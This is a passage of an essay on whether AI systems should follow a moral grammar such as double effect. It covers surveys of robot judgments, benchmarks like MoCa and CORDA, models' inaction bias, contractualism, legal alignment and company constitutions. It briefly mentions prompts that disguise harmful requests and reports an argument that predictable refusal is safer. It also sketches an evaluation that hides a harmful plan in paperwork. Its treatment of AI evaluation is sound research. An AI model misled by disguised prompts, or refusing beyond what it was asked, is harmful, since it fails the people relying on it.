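The repairman and the unexplained robot did not differ significantly on either question. Mentioning the engineers lowered approval of the robot by about ten points, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence about the engineers themselves is weaker, except that fewer people thought they should program the robot to divert the train than thought the unexplained robot should divert it. Chen and Xie suggest that programming a machine turns a tragic exception into a standing policy, or that people object to delegating such a decision at all. Of those who judged the programmed robot, 12.4% gave reasons related to robots' lack of moral agency.

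Every real AI system has engineers, so a designer should pay most attention to the last two rows. A moral grammar fitted to judgments of Hank and Ian describes something closer to the first row.

In Chen and Xie's sample, 89 people said that diverting the train was impermissible and that it should be done anyway. This is hard to reconcile with Mikhail's grammar, in which an obligatory act cannot also be forbidden. "Should" may be weaker than "obligatory", but his three categories have no place for an act that is wrong but ought to be done.

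### Whose verdicts to build in

Even if people judged machines exactly as they judge one another, they would still disagree about hard pairs of cases, and a rule has to give a single answer. If a company followed the majority on a case like Ned's, it could get either answer, depending on which survey its engineers read. If it let each user choose, two doctors in one hospital might have assistants that apply different principles to the same patient.

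Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, examine three common ways of choosing an AI system's values: collecting judgments from a crowd, training the system on people's ratings of its answers, and writing principles for it in a constitution. They argue that where reasonable people disagree, none of these gives a controversial answer enough justification or political legitimacy. A hospital could let an elected body or an assembly of patients choose the rule. The procedure would then make the rule legitimate, and a description of people's moral grammar would be one of the documents considered.

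Once someone has chosen the rules, engineers still have to get the system to follow them. *CORDA* (2026) is a benchmark that tests this. One of its prompts gives a model the footbridge story and a strictly ranked list of rules, including a ban on direct physical harm to humans and an instruction to minimize the total number of people harmed. The benchmark compares the model's choice with the ranking, and it counts a refusal to answer as choosing to do nothing, since doing nothing also has foreseeable consequences. The hospital needs the same policy, because an assistant that declines to assign a bed leaves it empty. But such a list is much cruder than double effect. It rules out the push, but it doesn't settle Ned's case, which depends on whether hitting a man with a redirected train counts as direct harm.

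### Predicting what people will think

A system that only predicts moral judgments avoids most of these difficulties. An assistant could warn the hospital's managers that nearly everyone would be outraged by Quota, and the warning would be useful even if nearly everyone were wrong. It could also learn separately how people judge humans and how they judge machines. For prediction, though, the moral grammar competes with systems that learn from examples and contain no stated principles.

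The best known of these is Delphi, which Liwei Jiang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021. They trained a language model on the Norm Bank, about 1.7 million judgments, mostly of everyday situations, and users could type in a situation and get a verdict. Jiang and colleagues presented this as a bottom-up approach in the spirit of Rawls's 1951 paper, because it starts from people's judgments rather than a moral theory. But Rawls wanted to find principles that explain the judgments, so that people could examine them, whereas Delphi produces verdicts without any such principles.

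According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Delphi handled small changes in context better than earlier models had, and many people found its answers to dilemmas intuitive. Critics objected that the judgments came from a narrow range of people, and that Delphi's makers presented it as a future source of moral judgment when it only represented the opinions in the Norm Bank. The second objection is close to Hare and Singer's complaint about Rawls, and critics could make it without knowing how Delphi worked.

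*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the choices of 75 model configurations, from 0.27 billion to a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), with the public's choices in the Moral Machine's dilemmas about self-driving cars. Agreement rises steadily with model size. However, these dilemmas ask whom the car should hit, and nobody's death helps to save anybody else, so a model could match the public perfectly and still not distinguish Ned's case from Oscar's.

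The models' predictions have a second problem. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that models express exaggerated, almost deterministic preferences where people's are graded. If 56% of people would permit an act, an accurate predictor should output 56%. Mikhail's model has the same fault to a greater degree, because it can only output yes or no.

The grammar might still be useful inside a predictor. In 2022 Zhijing Jin and colleagues tested language models on cases where people think it is acceptable to break a rule. The models predicted people's judgments better when the prompt led them step by step through the considerations that people plausibly use. An engineer could use an act tree the same way, asking a model to list the events, sort the good effects from the bad, work out which events the plan requires, and then estimate how many people would object. If this improved the estimates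 for unfamiliar cases, it would also be some evidence for act trees.

### What matched cases have shown about language models

Evaluators have mostly used trolley stories in the third way, as tests. *MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) collected 62 moral stories from four psychology papers and had 25 people answer yes or no to each. It labeled every story with the factors that psychologists think matter, including personal force and whether the harm was a means or a side effect. It compared each model's average approval of stories that had a given factor with its average approval of stories that didn't.

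No model clearly preferred harm as a side effect. Only ChatGPT and GPT-4 resembled people in their response to personal force. With "yes", "no" and "ambiguous" as the possible answers, GPT-4 matched people on 41.9% of the 62 stories and Delphi on 22.6%. Both scores are below the 47% that a program would have achieved by always answering "ambiguous", since people were nearly evenly divided on 29 of the stories.

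One of the models that Nie and colleagues tested labeled the moral factors correctly 70.9% of the time when given a few examples. So a system may be able to identify a harm as a means without this affecting its verdict. People show some signs of the same gap. In one experiment, their answers about "by" and "in order to" did not predict their verdicts.

These models are all old now, and newer ones differ from people in other ways. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, compared GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct with 285 Americans on 13 moral dilemmas and 9 conflicts between self-interest and the common good. As Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the models preferred inaction much more strongly than people did, whether or not acting meant breaking a moral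 rule. They also tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice, whereas people's answers changed much less.

A bias toward inaction or toward answering "no" would lead a model to condemn pushing the large man, which is also the verdict that the principle of double effect predicts. Evaluators testing for double effect therefore need extra versions of the case. For example, the trapdoor under the large man could be about to open by itself, and the question could be whether Victor may hold it shut. A model that answers that he may neither open the trapdoor nor hold it shut is just biased toward inaction.

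The last of Cheung and colleagues' four studies suggests where the biases come from. They compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version Meta had trained further as a chatbot had both biases. The version without that training did not, and neither did Centaur, which other researchers had trained on data from psychology experiments. Maier, one of the researchers, concluded that Meta had introduced the biases by training the model toward what the company and its users thought was good behavior for a chatbot. A moral grammarian might compare this to a child learning a rule that nobody meant to teach.

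*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" affected models' answers, and concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgments could not be upheld. A matched pair of stories is informative only if the difference between them affects a model's answers more than such trivial changes do.

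The models of 2026 do not always favor inaction. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five frontier models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, all said that one may divert the trolley in the classic switch case, and all labeled their reasoning utilitarian. The label is weak evidence that they count only lives, because double effect also permits diverting the trolley. Testing this requires cases where counting lives and applying double effect lead to different judgments.

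Researchers can also examine a model's internal representations. Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, studied whether the representations of 23 language models sort moral concepts as people do. They drew on prototype theory, which holds that people organize a concept around central examples, so that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. The models often failed to separate opposed moral categories or to distinguish typical from marginal examples within a category. Larger models had the same problem, as did models at every stage of training for good behavior.

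Li and colleagues then trained models on the same 251,334 human moral annotations in two ways. Ordinary training on answers taught the models the intended judgments, but it left their internal categories largely unchanged and made the models more vulnerable to prompts that disguise a harmful request. Directly training the internal categories improved explicit judgments less but made the models consistently harder to trick.

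This is close to the distinction between fitting people's judgments and describing the system behind them. The distinction matters in practice because a model can learn the right answers without acquiring the categories that would help it with unfamiliar cases. But the categories in this study are graded groupings of examples and contain nothing like act trees or deontic rules. If human moral judgment is adaptable because of prototypes, engineers should copy those rather than the grammar.

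Another limitation of matched stories, which better controls won't remove, is that somebody has already picked out the relevant facts. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the ethical competence of language models, and found that the vast majority use scenarios like this. Readers of the story of Ned learn that the train will slow down because it hits the man. The hospital assistant would get bed counts, lab results and a circular from the ministry, and would have to notice for itself that a death on Monday counts toward a new ward. An evaluation for such a system should hide the Quota plan among ordinary paperwork and test whether the assistant finds it and what it does then.

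### Agreements, laws and company documents

If double effect is a doubtful target, contractualism is one alternative. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) draws on contractualist psychology to propose that an AI system should aim at what the people it affects would agree to, and that it should take shortcuts as people do, such as simulating the bargain or following a rule that earlier bargains have produced.

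They suggest measuring an arrangement *x* by the product of what each of the *N* people affected would gain from it, compared with having no agreement:

Δu₁(x) × Δu₂(x) × … × Δu_N(x)

Suppose two hospital departments share equipment. One arrangement gives them gains of 9 and 1, and another gives each a gain of 4. The first has the larger total, 10 against 8, but the second has the larger product, 16 against 9, so the bargainers would choose it. The system should pick the method of reasoning with the highest expected product after subtracting a penalty for the effort the method requires. Simulating a bargain is worthwhile when the stakes are high and the usual rule may not apply.

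Levine and colleagues tried this on 240 cases that an AI agent might meet, such as whether to open a protected file belonging to a research collaborator whom nobody can reach. Following the usual rule gave the contractualist answer in half of the cases but not in the other half. Models told to follow rules did well on the first half and badly on the second. Models that simulated a bargain were nearly perfect on both but wrote the longest answers. Models that first decided which method to use were usually accurate and wrote answers of intermediate length. The researchers wrote both the cases and the correct answers, using contractualism as the standard. The experiment shows that models can reason this way when prompted, but it does not test whether they should.

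The hospital is a harder case for this proposal. A patient who already knows that he won't get a bed gains nothing, so the product of the patients' gains is zero however much the others gain. The bargain therefore has to concern a policy that people accept before they know who will be ill. If each person is equally likely to be any of the eight patients, leaving the beds empty on Monday raises everyone's chance of survival from 2/8 to 6/8, in both Storm and Quota. To condemn Quota, a contractualist can point out that the ministry is also a party to the agreement, and would not agree to open wards for deaths that a hospital had arranged. Levine and colleagues do require agreements to be free of deception and manipulation. But a believer in double effect will reply that the worst thing about Quota is what the assistant does to the two patients, which would be just as bad if the ministry didn't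 mind.

Kolt and colleagues propose the law as the target instead. AI systems would follow the legal rules that would apply to them if they were human, and use lawyers' methods of interpretation for cases the rules do not settle. Legal concepts would also serve as a model for making AI systems trustworthy and cooperative. The main advantage is that in a democracy, laws come from a public process that people recognize as legitimate, whereas a company's engineers have no such standing. A law also gives a definite answer that everyone has to act on, even when the public is split, as it is over Ned's case.

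New laws in California and New York already refer to AI conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it. These categories resemble Mikhail's bans on battery and homicide, and they raise the same question about what a machine intends. It can also be unclear which law an AI should follow. A hospital's AI assistant may run on servers in one country and treat patients in another, and the two countries may have different rules about moving a dying patient without his consent. Kolt and colleagues call legal alignment a lower bound, to which other approaches can add. The assistant would have to respect standards of care and laws against discrimination, but it would still have to choose whom to treat first when the law allows either order.

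The companies that build the most capable models have not adopted a moral grammar or any other complete theory. In January 2026 Amanda Askell, Joe Carlsmith and colleagues at Anthropic published a new constitution for the company's Claude models. They generally prefer developing good judgment in a model to giving it strict rules, and they do not commit Claude to a fixed ethical framework. They want it to treat moral questions as open, spread its confidence over several views, and adjust principles and intuitions in light of each other, a method Rawls called reflective equilibrium. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, relies heavily on ranking instructions by who gave them.

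Anthropic's constitution does make a few exceptions, actions that Claude must never take however good the argument for them seems, such as helping to make biological weapons. Like Mikhail's ban on battery, these prohibitions limit Claude's own actions and don't require it to prevent the same harms everywhere. But Askell and colleagues defend them by arguing that predictable refusal is safer than case-by-case judgment when the stakes are so high, and don't appeal to shared moral intuitions. The prohibitions are also short enough for anybody to state.

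Kolt and colleagues object that companies write such documents with too little public input, and the objection would apply equally to a company that built the principle of double effect into its model. Under a document like Anthropic's, no rule about means decides Quota in advance. The hospital would have to depend on the model's judgment, and would be wise to run the simulation with the indifferent ministry before letting the assistant assign a bed.
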